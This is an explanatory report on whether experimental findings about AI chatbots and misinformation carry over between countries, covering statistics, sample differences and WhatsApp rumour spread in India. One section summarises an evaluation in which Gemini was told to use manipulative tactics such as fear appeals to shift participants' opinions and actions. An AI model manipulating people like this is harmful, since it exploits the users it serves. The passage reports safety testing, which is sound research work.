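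Differences in effects between countries are hard to explain with only a few trials. The economist Rachael Meager put data from trials of microcredit, the offer of small loans to poor households, into a common form. The lenders differed in their interest rates, loan sizes and promotion. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, use her data to study what can be learned about one country, such as Bosnia and Herzegovina, from trials in six others. Six countries give only five independent comparisons, but the researchers want to account for nine features of the lending environment. The effects of at least four combinations of those features would therefore remain unknown even if every trial were perfectly precise.

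Suppose the chatbot lowers belief by 8 points in a country where people trust the press and get their news from public feeds, and by 2 points in a country where they distrust the press and get their news through messaging apps. If the effects of the two traits add up, together they account for the 6-point difference, but the two trials can't show how much each trait contributes. The trials are enough to forecast an effect of exactly 5 points in a country midway between the two on both traits. But for a country where people trust the press and get their news through messaging apps, the trials alone are consistent with any effect.

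Boyarsky and colleagues narrow such forecasts by adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how the range changes. If neither trait can change the effect by more than 5 points, messaging apps must remove between 1 and 5 points, and the effect in the country with a trusted press and messaging apps is between 3 and 7. A limit of 2 points would contradict the trials, since the traits together could then remove only 4 of the 6 points. Other useful assumptions are that a trait can only weaken the effect, or that combinations of traits matter less than the traits themselves. In the microcredit data, the same assumption narrowed the range much more for some countries than for others, where it made very little difference.

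The charity would learn more about each trait's effect from one trial in a country with messaging apps and a trusted press, which has only one of the traits, than from ten trials in countries with both or neither.

### Using measured differences to predict the rest

Reweighting for measured traits leaves some of the variation between sites unexplained. *Beyond Reweighting* finds that those traits can also help indicate how large the unexplained part is. It draws on 680 studies at 65 sites, from two projects in which many teams ran the same experiments. Between pairs of sites, the difference in results that remained after adjusting for measured traits was too large to ignore, but it was often no larger than the difference in the traits themselves.

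The pattern appears only when both differences are standardised, meaning each is divided by its own ordinary spread. A plausible explanation is that places differ through many small accidents, which affect measured and unmeasured traits alike. If so, two sites with similar ages, schooling and politics are probably similar in other ways too, and researchers can use the size of the gap in measured traits to decide how much to widen the margin of error.

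Using measured differences to set an allowance for unmeasured ones helps most when the places are alike. In the invented survey, 25% of villagers and 80% of panel members were experienced internet users, a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations. Allowing for unmeasured differences of that size would probably make the charity's forecast too wide to use. The method also fails when one large cause differs, because the measured traits may not reflect it. For example, a village where nobody expects the police to come might be much like its neighbours in age, schooling and phone use.

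### Reducing social media use in 23 countries

A larger test is under way. In *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) plan to have people in 23 countries cut their use of social media for two weeks. The experiment should include more than 8,000 people and will measure knowledge of the news, exposure to online hostility, attitudes towards other groups, and well-being. The team will also examine whether the effects depend on a country's income, inequality and level of democracy. *Nature* accepted the plan before the main data collection, scheduled for 2026, and has committed in principle to publishing the results whatever they are. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

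*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) compared Americans who left Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 election with Americans who left for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041. In an exploratory analysis, people over 35 produced most of the Facebook effect and women under 25 most of the Instagram effect, so the average effect could differ between countries because users' ages differ.

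Effects this small will be hard to compare between countries. Eight thousand people in 23 countries is about 350 in each, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.11 standard deviations per country, nearly twice the American effect of leaving Facebook. If the true effect varied between countries with a τ of 0.05, almost as large as the American effect itself, the experiment would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting the variation, by a rough calculation. Measuring well-being beforehand would improve the odds, and the effects on news knowledge may be larger. Still, a finding of no significant differences in well-being would not show that the effect is the same everywhere.

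Rathje and colleagues have left the results of their three pilot experiments out of the public plan because they also intend to ask academics and the public to predict the main findings. The charity depends on informed people being able to guess how an effect will differ from country to country, and these predictions will test whether they can.

### Treatments that travelled well and badly

Results from brief scenarios that ask only for a reaction have held up well in other countries, as in the foreign-policy experiments. So has the tendency of people to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* tested this with false headlines about COVID-19 on 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines. Those who had already seen a headline judged it 4.4% more accurate in India and 7.0%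 more accurate in the Philippines. Participants needed no new skill and only had to read the headlines twice. This is a problem for the charity, because a chatbot that repeats the rumour to refute it might make the story more familiar.

Treatments that teach a skill have a mixed record. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News* describes tips like Facebook's as effective in the United States and numerous other countries, but they had no detectable effect in Uttar Pradesh. Games have done worse. A game that had taught Western players to spot manipulation failed in rural India, and *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no evidence that a similar game helped players tell true Indian headlines from false ones. That experiment had only about 150 participants, so it could have missed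 a modest benefit.

The results of development programmes have held up least well in other countries, probably because the programmes depend on staff, money and local institutions as well as on the people who receive them. These comparisons are rough, since nobody has run all the treatments in the same set of countries, and researchers testing how widely a theory holds tend to choose experiments that already work. The charity's chatbot resembles several of these kinds of treatment. Like a survey scenario, it is the same everywhere, but villagers have to read, type and ask questions, and they may take in as little of its replies as most of the Indian online sample did of the tips. Unlike a printed list, it can explain a point again when a villager misunderstands, but only if the villager stays in the conversation long enough to ask.

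## Reading AI experiments run in more than one country

By late 2026, researchers had run several experiments in which people in more than one country talked to an AI model or read messages it had written. These are closer to the charity's plan than experiments with lists of tips or foreign-policy scenarios. Most cover only two or three countries, too few for a useful estimate of the between-country standard deviation. The charity can still learn from an experiment if it can find the effect in each country and the margin of error on the difference between those effects. Papers often omit that margin of error, and the paper on the largest experiment omits the effects in each country as well.

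### Different answers and different effects

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people. The researchers recruited 10,101 people through crowd-working platforms: 3,590 in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. Participants rated their opinion about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the question for at least five turns with Gemini, which had been told to argue for one side and, in half of these conversations, to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. Afterwards everyone rated their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

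The manipulative chatbot did better on health when judged by levels, but better on finance when judged by effects. The level of an outcome is how often it occurs, and the effect is how much the treatment changes it. Among people who did not start out opposed to the favoured side, 49% of those who met the chatbot in the finance experiments moved at least halfway towards full agreement, compared with 17% of the card readers, an effect of 32 points. In the health experiments, the figures were 59% and 58%, an effect of 1 point. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive.

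For each of three topics, the paper compared countries on the levels of four outcomes: a strengthened opinion, a reversed opinion, a commitment in principle (such as a petition) and a commitment of money. This gave 12 comparisons for each pair of countries. Of the 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States, 22 showed a statistically significant difference. Britain and the United States were more alike, with no significant difference in seven of 12 comparisons. (The main text gives nine of 14, but the appendix lists only 12.) The paper concludes that results on AI manipulation from one region may not apply in another.

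Each of these comparisons combined the card readers with the people who had talked to Gemini. If 30% of card readers and 40% of people who talked to Gemini signed a petition in Britain, compared with 50% and 60% in India, Gemini's effect would be 10 points in both countries. But because two thirds of participants talked to Gemini, 37% of all British participants and 57% of all Indian participants would sign, and the test would find a large difference. The test can also miss a real difference in Gemini's effect. If 30% of card readers and 45% of people who talked to Gemini signed in Britain, and 40% of both groups signed in India, the effect would be 15 points in Britain and zero in India, but 40% of participants would sign in each country.

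Readers cannot calculate from the paper or its appendices whether Gemini had a larger effect in India than in Britain. The appendix tables list people who read cards separately from people who talked with Gemini but combine the three countries, while the chart of results by country combines the groups. Akbulut and colleagues aim to release their data, which would make the calculation quick.

The study is good evidence that, in the three samples combined, talking to Gemini changed more opinions on finance and public policy than reading cards did. It is also good evidence that the Indian participants were more willing than the others to sign, donate or ask for advice on public policy and health, but less likely to strengthen their opinions. It provides no evidence that Gemini's manipulation worked better or worse on them. Akbulut and colleagues' advice to test a model in every region where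 people will use it may still be sound, but their comparison of countries doesn't support it.

Baseline rates affect how researchers should compare effects across countries. A rise from 10% to 20% and a rise from 50% to 60% are both 10 points, but the first multiplies the odds by 2.25 and the second by 1.5. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios. If they published one for each country, the same 10-point rise could have a smaller odds ratio in India only because more Indians commit themselves without persuasion. The charity wants to know how many villagers stop believing the story, so it should compare countries in percentage points.

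### The same effect at different levels

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested a fact-checking chatbot in the United States, India and Singapore, and reports the numbers that the Gemini study lacks. Participants saw genuine photographs with false captions, such as a picture of trains in Singapore presented as proof of progress in India. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive links to sources, a written explanation, a five-step conversation with the chatbot, or unrelated news. About 2,200 people were in the chatbot and control groups. Afterwards, participants rated how willing they were to share the false claims, from 1 to 5.

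| Willingness to share false claims | United States | India | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 2.10 | 3.35 | 2.46 |
| Chatbot group | 1.97 | 3.17 | 2.29 |
| Effect of the chatbot | −0.13 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

The chatbot reduced willingness to share false claims by similar amounts in all three countries. Indians who had talked to it were still far more willing to share them than Americans who had received no help, so India would stand out in a comparison of levels, as it did in the Gemini study.

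Jaidka and colleagues nevertheless write that sharing intentions moved in India and Singapore but not in the United States, where the study ran in the weeks before the 2024 presidential election. For the chatbot, this contrast rests on an effect that was statistically significant in India, just missed significance in Singapore and missed it by more in the United States. The effects in India and the United States differ by only 0.05, and the confidence interval for that difference runs from about −0.19 to 0.28. Researchers have to test the difference between countries directly, because a significant result in one and a non-significant result in another are not evidence that the effects differ.

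The evidence of a difference is stronger for the links to sources. They lowered willingness to share by 0.29 in Singapore and raised it by 0.04 in the United States, and the interval for the gap, about 0.09 to 0.58, excludes zero. But a reader could calculate nine such gaps for sharing, so this one needs further checking before it counts as a finding.

The chatbot also made people slightly better at telling true captions from false ones. On a five-point scale, the gain was 0.055 in the United States, 0.054 in India and 0.069 in Singapore. These gains are similar partly by luck, because each has a margin of error of at least 0.08. The true effects in India and the United States could differ by as much as 0.12 in either direction, about twice the estimated effect in each country.

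A week later, participants judged more captions without help. Compared with the control group, people who had used the chatbot did worse by 0.16 in India, 0.15 in Singapore and 0.01 in the United States. A test for differences between countries found none (p = 0.77). Jaidka and colleagues treat this as ruling them out, but the trial had too little statistical power to do that. It had only a 24% chance of detecting a loss of the size observed in Singapore and a 41% chance in India, and a difference between two countries is harder to detect than an effect in one.

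A comparison in their appendix is less reassuring. If the starting point is the last false caption each person judged in the first session, instead of the average of all the captions, participants in India show a loss of 0.53 and Americans a gain of 0.05. By a rough calculation, a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Whether the chatbot's benefit faded differently in India therefore depends on how the researchers measure the starting point. This is the most worrying result in any of these studies for the charity, which plans to offer a fact-checking chatbot in India, although the comparison based on the average of all captions is less noisy.

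### What "replicated" leaves open

Researchers often run an experiment in a rich country, repeat it in a poorer one, find a significant effect in both and say that the result replicated. Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, did this with 554 people in Britain and 250 in Kenya. They built four kinds of chatbot conversation: a role-play in which participants imagined themselves as refugees leaving home or arriving at a border, an interview about participants' views, a conversation that encouraged empathy, and one that corrected misconceptions. A control group chatted about cats and dogs, and another group read a flyer. Participants rated their support for refugees before and after, on scales from 0 to 100.

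Compared with the chat about cats and dogs, the role-play increased support by 9.7 points in Britain, with a standard error of 1.5, and by 12.6 points in Kenya, with a standard error of 2.7. Bashardoust and colleagues say that the pattern replicated and that the effects generalise beyond Western contexts. For the direction of the role-play's effect in these two samples, this is fair. The size is another matter. The difference between the countries is

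12.6 − 9.7 = 2.9 points

Its standard error combines the errors of both estimates:

√(1.5² + 2.7²) ≈ 3.1 points

The 95% confidence interval for the difference is therefore

2.9 ± 1.96 × 3.1, or from about −3.2 to 9.0 points

The role-play's effect in Kenya could be a third smaller than in Britain or almost twice as large. If the true effects had differed by half the British effect (about 4.9 points), the two experiments together would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference.

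Detecting such a difference takes far more people than detecting the effect itself. Suppose that n people in one country are just enough to detect an effect reliably. Comparing two countries adds the errors of both estimates, which doubles the variance (the square of the standard error), so each country needs 2n people to measure the difference as precisely as the single effect. If the difference is half as large as the effect, the standard error must also be half as large. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample. The total is

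2 × 4 × n = 8n people in each country

The American team needs about 700 people for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in belief from 40% to 30%. For the same chance of detecting that the chatbot works half as well in India, it would need about 5,600 people in each country. Hardly any AI experiments are this large, so most papers that report no difference between countries used samples too small to reliably detect one of this size.

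The conversation that corrected misconceptions is the closest to the charity's chatbot. It raised support for refugees by 1.1 points in Britain, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 6.9 points in Kenya, which was significant. The interval for the difference between the two countries runs from about −0.5 to 12.1 points, so it could be due to chance, but correcting misconceptions most likely worked better in Kenya. Support for refugee policies followed the same pattern, rising 1.3 points in Britain and 6.4 in Kenya, but these results come from the same people, so they add less evidence than a separate experiment would.

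The paper advises campaigns to put empathy and imagining oneself as a refugee ahead of purely informational messages. The British results support this advice, but among the Kenyans, correcting misconceptions raised support for refugee policies by 6.4 points and the role-play raised it by 6.0. Someone who used the British ranking to choose a campaign in Kenya might reject an approach that works equally well there. The Kenyan results also don't show that the chatbot works better than cheaper alternatives. The conversation correcting misconceptions increased support for refugees by 2.7 points more than the flyer did, but the study was too small to distinguish that gap from zero.

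### Where the effects themselves differed

The difference in effects between three of the countries in these studies is hard to put down to chance. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the American presidential election of 2024, the Canadian federal election of April 2025 or the Polish presidential election of May 2025. The Canadian experiment had more than 1,500 participants and the Polish one more than 2,100, according to Science in Poland. One outcome was whom participants said they would vote for if the election were held that day. The table gives the increase in the share choosing each candidate when the chatbot argued for that candidate rather than the rival.

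| Country | Candidate | Increase, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

All six effects are positive and significant, which is strong evidence that these chatbots could move voting intentions in the intended direction in all three countries. The effects in Canada and Poland are about three times as large as in the United States. Carney's gain exceeds Harris's by 5.4 points, with an interval from about 1.8 to 9.0. The gap between Poilievre and Trump is larger and equally clear, but the interval for the gap between Nawrocki and Trump just includes zero. Ratings of the candidates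 from 0 to 100 show a similar pattern. Smithsonian magazine reports average shifts of about ten points in Canada and Poland, compared with almost four among Trump supporters and just over two among Harris supporters.

Someone who had only the American result and assumed that effects are smaller abroad would have lowered the estimate for other countries when they should have raised it.

The study can't show that anything about the countries caused the difference. The American figures average two versions of the conversation, one about the candidates' policies and one about their personalities, while the Canadian and Polish figures are for a standard version that the researchers compared with more restricted ones. When the researchers told the chatbot in Canada not to use facts and evidence, its effect on support for Poilievre fell by 6.9 points, which is about as large as the gap between the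 countries. The elections were also months apart, so newer models could explain part of a later experiment's larger effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that two releases of the same model seven months apart differed by about 3 points in how far they moved British opinions.

The results may differ between countries because Americans had firmer opinions about their candidates, particularly Trump, than Canadians and Poles had about theirs. Three countries are too few to separate this explanation from others, or to give a useful forecast for a fourth. With three countries, the multiplier for the prediction interval is 12.7, compared with 2.31 for ten, and the interval extends more than 40 points on either side of the average. A party strategist in India could conclude from this study that a chatbot would probably move voting intentions in the intended direction, but could not say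 by how much.

### Does humanlike design backfire in Japan?

In one study, the effect of making a chatbot more humanlike seemed to change direction between countries. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, first asked 1,100 people in ten countries to chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food and rate how human it seemed. They then recruited another 2,400 people, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States, and varied the chatbot in two ways. It had either a human name and icon, informal language and an irregular response speed, or a robot icon and a steady, neutral style. It was also either warm and curious about the user or factual, which made four versions in all.

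Overall, participants found the more humanlike versions more human. The researchers measured trust by asking people how much they trusted the chatbot and by giving them points they could entrust to it in a game with real rewards. Across the whole sample, people entrusted about as many points to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one. Brazilians reported more trust in humanlike chatbots. Japanese participants reported less trust, and less desire to use the AI again, when the chatbot had the human name and style but a factual manner. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the same design choices can build trust in one country and undermine it in another.

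The evidence for this reversal is thin. With about 100 people for each version in each country, each estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.14 standard deviations, so the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more. The paper reports 108 estimates, covering six outcomes for three humanlike versions in six countries. If humanlike design had no effect anywhere, about five would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. The Japanese decline in trust appeared with one of the three versions, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found it in an exploratory analysis. In their results, they warn that they are not drawing definitive conclusions about countries, but in their discussion they describe a "backlash" among Japanese participants and write of abandoning one-size-fits-all design.

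The firmer result is that humanlike design did not increase behavioural trust in the whole sample, but an average effect of zero could still combine gains in some countries with losses in others. To establish that the effect reverses between Brazil and Japan, the team could repeat the experiment in both countries with several times as many people, naming in advance the version and outcome it expects to differ. If the reversal is real, the two effects have opposite signs, so the gap between them is larger than either effect and the sample would not have to be eight times as large.

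A design with more countries could also show whether Brazil and Japan are extremes of a wide range. *AI meets politics* (2026), published online in *New Media & Society* in June, tests political messages written with AI in 15 countries and compares messages targeted by political orientation, age and personality. Fifteen countries are enough for a rough estimate of the between-country standard deviation, and the multiplier for a prediction interval falls to about 2.2. Because the study tests messages rather than conversations, the charity could learn little from it about its chatbot. But a reader who wants to apply the results in a sixteenth country should look for the standard deviation before checking which of the 15 results were significant.

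### Young panels and an age gap

Even a well-measured difference in effects between two countries may come from who took part. In the refugee study, 88% of the Kenyans were aged 18 to 34, compared with 39% of the British participants. The team recruited both groups through Prolific, which has a small pool of Kenyans. It aimed for 583 Kenyans, stopped after two weeks with 271, and analysed 250. To find that many, it required only fluent English of Kenyans, while British participants needed English as their first language and at least 50 completed studies. The Kenyans also reported more contact with refugees, averaging 45 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 13 in Britain. The 2.9-point gap in the role-play's effect might therefore reflect age, experience with surveys, contact with refugees or something else about Kenya.

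Age can also explain part of a difference in levels. In the fact-checking trial, 36% of the Americans were 65 or older, while 65% of the Indians were under 35. Older people were less willing to share false claims in both countries, but the pattern was much stronger among Americans. The difference in age would account for about 0.7 of the 1.25-point gap between the two control groups if the American pattern held in both countries, and about 0.2 if the Indian pattern did.

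Researchers can reweight both samples to the same mix of ages, or compare only people of the same age. The refugee study had 214 participants under 35 in Britain and 220 in Kenya. Comparing only these participants is possible, but it would leave about 36 people for each kind of conversation in each country.

Matching ages doesn't make young Kenyans on Prolific representative of Kenya. Similarly, the results from Guess and colleagues' online participants in India were a poor guide to how villagers there responded.

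### The same question in two languages

People also use rating scales differently. In some countries they may tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, or to choose the high end of a scale. If such a habit adds half a point to every answer, it cancels out when researchers subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's. This is a strong reason to compare effects across countries rather than average ratings. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave the chatbot an average of 3.98 out of 5 for seeming human, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The chatbot may really have seemed more human to them, or they may have given higher ratings in general. The wording of the questions clearly prompted some answers. Three quarters of participants rated the chatbot as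 conscious to some degree, but fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness when asked in their own words what had made it seem human or not.

Subtracting the control group's average from the treatment group's doesn't remove every effect of how people answer surveys. If people in one country use the ends of a scale and people in another stay near the middle, the same change of mind produces a larger measured effect in the first country. A habit of agreeing can also put the control group's scores so close to the top of the scale that the treatment has little room to raise scores further.

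Jaidka and colleagues designed one of their measures to offset people's tendency to agree with whatever they are asked. They asked how truthful and how fake each caption was, both from 1 to 5, and for false captions averaged the "fake" rating with 6 minus the "truthful" rating. Someone who answers 5 to both questions scores (5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3, the middle of the scale, and so does someone who answers 1 to both. Willingness to share was measured with a single question, so it had no such correction, and it was the measure on which Indian and American levels differed most.

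Translation adds another difficulty because the words for "trust" in two languages can cover different feelings. Researchers can have one person translate a question and another translate it back, which catches mistakes but may miss a shift in meaning. A better check is to test whether the questions in a scale relate to each other in the same way in each country. If people who trust a chatbot tend to want to use it again in Brazil but not in Japan, a change in the "trust" score may mean different things in the two countries.

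### Money, materials and models

The same payment can be worth more in one country than in another. Bashardoust and colleagues paid participants £9 in both Britain and Kenya, but £9 buys considerably more in Kenya. A generous payment could make people more eager to give the answers the researchers seem to want. Random assignment wouldn't remove this effect, because the role-play about fleeing home makes the study's purpose obvious, while the comparison chat about cats and dogs does not.

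Akbulut and colleagues instead adjusted the bonus by country. In the public-policy experiments, they offered a guaranteed $3, £3 or ₹180 and measured how many people gave some of it away. At the exchange rate ₹180 is worth about two dollars, but it buys more in India than two dollars does in the United States, so it's unclear whether giving up half of it is a smaller or larger sacrifice. In the instructions for the investment task, British and American participants read that they could lose half of their stake, while Indian participants read that they could lose part or all of it. But the payout table showed a loss of half for everyone. Indian participants who kept the money may have been responding to the warning.

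Researchers often adapt the materials to each country, because identical ones would be unfamiliar in some places. Indian participants in the Gemini study discussed farm subsidies and chose between Indian investment funds. In the fact-checking trial, each Indian participant judged two or three of the six captions, while the Americans and Singaporeans judged all six. Local materials make each experiment more realistic, but they could also explain any difference between the countries. Researchers can add one task that is identical in every country and check whether the gap between countries appears on both that task and the local ones.

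The AI may also perform differently across countries, since a model may make more mistakes in Hindi or Swahili than in English. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had people chat in their own languages but kept the hidden instructions to the chatbot in English. Bashardoust and colleagues avoided the problem in Kenya by excluding people who weren't fluent in English. To separate the effect of language from that of country, a team could recruit people who speak both Hindi and English and randomly assign half of them to each language. If the effect were smaller in Hindi, the model or the translation would be the likely cause, since the two groups would otherwise be alike. The charity could run this test in an Indian city for much less than a full trial in the villages, although people who speak both languages well have usually had more schooling than the villagers.

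The same chatbot is also foreign in one country and domestic in another. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, found that a chatbot persuaded Americans equally well whether they thought it was Chinese or American. But all 403 participants were American, so the result doesn't show how villagers in India would respond to an American chatbot.

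## What changes when news travels through messaging apps

In nearly all the AI experiments described so far, each participant talked to a chatbot or read a message alone, then answered researchers' questions. In rural north India, the story about kidnappers often reaches a villager in a group chat, from someone she knows, and she can forward it within seconds. The chatbot would therefore be responding to a story in a different form, and any change in her behaviour would also affect the people she would have sent it to.

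### How a private chat differs from a public feed

On a public feed such as Facebook's, the platform's software ranks posts, and the company can attach a warning to a false post or show it to fewer people. WhatsApp groups show every message in the order members post it, as Carney (2023) explains in *The Effect of Social Media on Voters*. WhatsApp also can't moderate messages by content, because end-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipients read them.

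The American team showed the false story to every panel member and then started a conversation about it. On WhatsApp, encryption prevents the charity's chatbot from detecting which stories are going round a family's groups. For the same reason, WhatsApp's work with fact-checkers depends on users sending them suspicious messages, as the company explains on disinfocode.eu, a European site where platforms report what they do about disinformation. The chatbot would help only villagers who bring the story to it, and we can't tell from the panel experiment how many would.

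The panel also heard the story from strangers running a survey, whereas WhatsApp messages spread through repeated sharing among trusted contacts. Garimella (2026), in *Political Manipulation of the Israel-Hamas Conflict on WhatsApp in India*, cites research suggesting that this makes people less sceptical. Sumitra Badrinathan, the political scientist whose fact-checking lessons had failed in India, told Masih (2025), in *India's Misinformation Problem Is Deeply Social*, that Indian children learn to defer to elders, so they don't question what a parent or uncle forwards. But the person who forwards a message often didn't write it, and Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, describe viral WhatsApp messages as nearly anonymous because nothing attached to them identifies the author. A villager may therefore believe a message because she trusts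 the brother-in-law who forwarded it, without knowing who wrote it. A survey question about trust in newspapers would not measure this trust, so the charity should also ask villagers how far they trust the people who send them news.

Panel members talked to the chatbot in private. In a group, calling a story false means contradicting one member in front of the rest, which people rarely do. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,391 viral messages from private groups in India, Indonesia and Colombia. Misinformation made up more than 25% of them in India, 30% in Indonesia and 10% in Colombia, yet members challenged a false claim in only a handful of cases. These samples can't be used to rank the countries, since the Indian messages came from 31 young Hindu men in one village and the Indonesian ones from 74 students. The chatbot might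 therefore change a villager's mind without her group finding out.

The form of the story also matters. Panel members typed, while Indian groups are full of pictures. Much of what researchers know about these groups comes from data donation, in which people let a research team copy messages from groups they choose to share, with names and phone numbers removed. Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2026), in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, studied 5.16 million messages that 3,500 people in Uttar Pradesh donated between October 2023 and June 2024. Images and videos made up about half of all the messages, and 93% of the viral messages that a professional fact-checker judged to be misinformation. Carney adds that people who can't read or type still use WhatsApp, through photos, videos and voice recordings.

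A chatbot that argues well about a typed story may not handle a shaky video as well. Nemani and Garimella (2026), in *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, found that AI models could identify political content and news in donated Indian messages but were much less reliable at recognising misinformation and hate speech. Human reviewers from the same area often disagreed with one another. For most categories they scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, so part of the difficulty is in the judgement itself.

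WhatsApp also caps forwarding, and it tightened the caps after killings that followed rumours in India. A user can forward a message to at most five groups at once, or to only one if the message has already been forwarded many times. A survey that counts how many participants would share a story doesn't measure how these caps affect the number of people each participant would reach.

### One effect on a person, two effects on a village

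Researchers call it interference when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. An experiment on separate panel members assumes this doesn't happen, and a hypothetical chain of messages shows how much the experiment can miss as a result.

Suppose that 6% of the people who receive the kidnapping story forward it, each to 20 private chats with one reader in each. On average, every message produces

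20 × 0.06 = 1.2 more messages

and the rumour grows. A hundred first copies lead to about 620 new ones in the tenth round of forwarding and about 3,800 in the twentieth. Now suppose that everyone has talked to the chatbot, which cuts the share who forward by a quarter, to 4.5%. Each message then produces 20 × 0.045 = 0.9 more, and the rumour dies out.

If the app lets users forward a message to only five chats, each message leads to an average of 5 × 0.06 = 0.3 more messages without the chatbot and 0.225 with it, so the rumour dies out either way.

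| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 20 chats: new messages from each message | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 20 chats: total from 100 first copies | Keeps growing | 1,000 |
| 5 chats: new messages from each message | 0.3 | 0.225 |
| 5 chats: total from 100 first copies | 143 | 129 |

An experiment on individuals would find the same effect in both cases, a quarter fewer people forwarding. In the first case the chatbot ends a growing rumour, and in the second it prevents 14 messages out of 143. (These are averages. Even at 1.2, most single messages lead nowhere, because 94% of recipients forward nothing.)

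Cutting forwarding by a quarter turns growth into decline only if each message would otherwise produce between 1 and 1.33 more. Above that range the rumour keeps growing, though more slowly. If only one villager in five talks to the chatbot, as in the earlier example, forwarding falls by just 5% overall, and each message produces 1.14 more. To bring that figure down to 1, two thirds of recipients would have to use the chatbot. Even the 5% cut would reduce the number of new copies in the tenth round from about 620 to 370.

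To use this calculation, the charity needs the share of people who forward a story and the number of chats they send it to. Most experiments measure something else. The fact-checking trial in the United States, India and Singapore, for instance, measured people's average willingness to share a claim. That average could fall because everyone became slightly less keen or because a few heavy forwarders stopped, and the two changes would affect a rumour's spread very differently.

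Interference also makes a trial inside one village misleading. If the charity offered the chatbot to a random half of the villagers, both halves would still be in the same groups and receive the same messages. Comparing them would show no difference in how many people saw the rumour, even if the chatbot had made it rarer for everybody. The charity could avoid this by randomly assigning whole villages, although some messages would still cross between them. It would then need many villages, just as comparing countries requires many countries.

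### Forwarding in Uttar Pradesh

The invented chain has one reader per chat, but real groups are much larger. The median group in the Uttar Pradesh data had 104 members, so a single forward can reach a hundred people, and a rumour can still travel far under a cap of five chats. Most messages don't, since about 70% of the donated messages had not been forwarded at all and about 1.4% had been forwarded five times or more.

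Liu, Rahimian and Garimella estimated how the messages moved between groups. They knew when a message appeared in each donated group but not where it came from, so they inferred the most likely paths from the timing. They then estimated the shape of the whole tree of paths, assuming they could see about 2% of the groups. On average, each group passed viral misinformation to 3.68 other groups, and the messages spread through nearly five layers. The average number of groups was 3.47 for other viral messages, such as greetings, advertisements and religious content, and 2.85 for unclassified messages, most of which were not viral.

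The paper concludes that harmful messages spread more widely than normal ones. But the fact-checker classified only messages that WhatsApp had already marked as "forwarded many times", so most of the difference between harmful and unclassified messages comes from comparing viral content with ordinary content. Compared with other viral messages, misinformation passed to only about 6% more groups at each step.

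These estimates suggest that the charity's chatbot could also keep a rumour out of most of the groups it would have entered, without stopping it altogether. If the chatbot cut the 3.68 by a quarter, to 2.76, the rumour would still spread, but over five layers it would reach about 250 groups instead of about 930, counting the group where it started.

This calculation is too rough for the charity to use 3.68 to forecast the next rumour. The researchers dropped every message that appeared in only one group, so the figure describes only messages that had already spread to more than one. When they tested their method on simulated chains about six layers deep, it overestimated the depth by 17% to 25%, and the real chains seem to be about as shallow. The calculation also assumes that the chatbot would not change the number of layers.

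### What group members add

Carney tested whether messages matter more when they come with other people's replies. Before the 2021 state election in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, Carney recruited 3,056 WhatsApp users through Facebook advertisements and randomly assigned them to three conditions. Some joined a real WhatsApp group run by one of the two main parties. Others joined a copy of such a group, where a program reposted everything the party's officials wrote but members couldn't post. The control group joined neither.

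After about four weeks, people in the full groups were 0.17 standard deviations better at telling true headlines from false ones. Most of the gain came from greater confidence in true stories about the party whose group they had joined, while belief in false stories did not change detectably. People who started with moderate views rated that party 0.20 standard deviations higher relative to its rival. The officials' messages alone had no significant effect on knowledge or preferences. The difference between the two kinds of group was statistically significant on a combined index.

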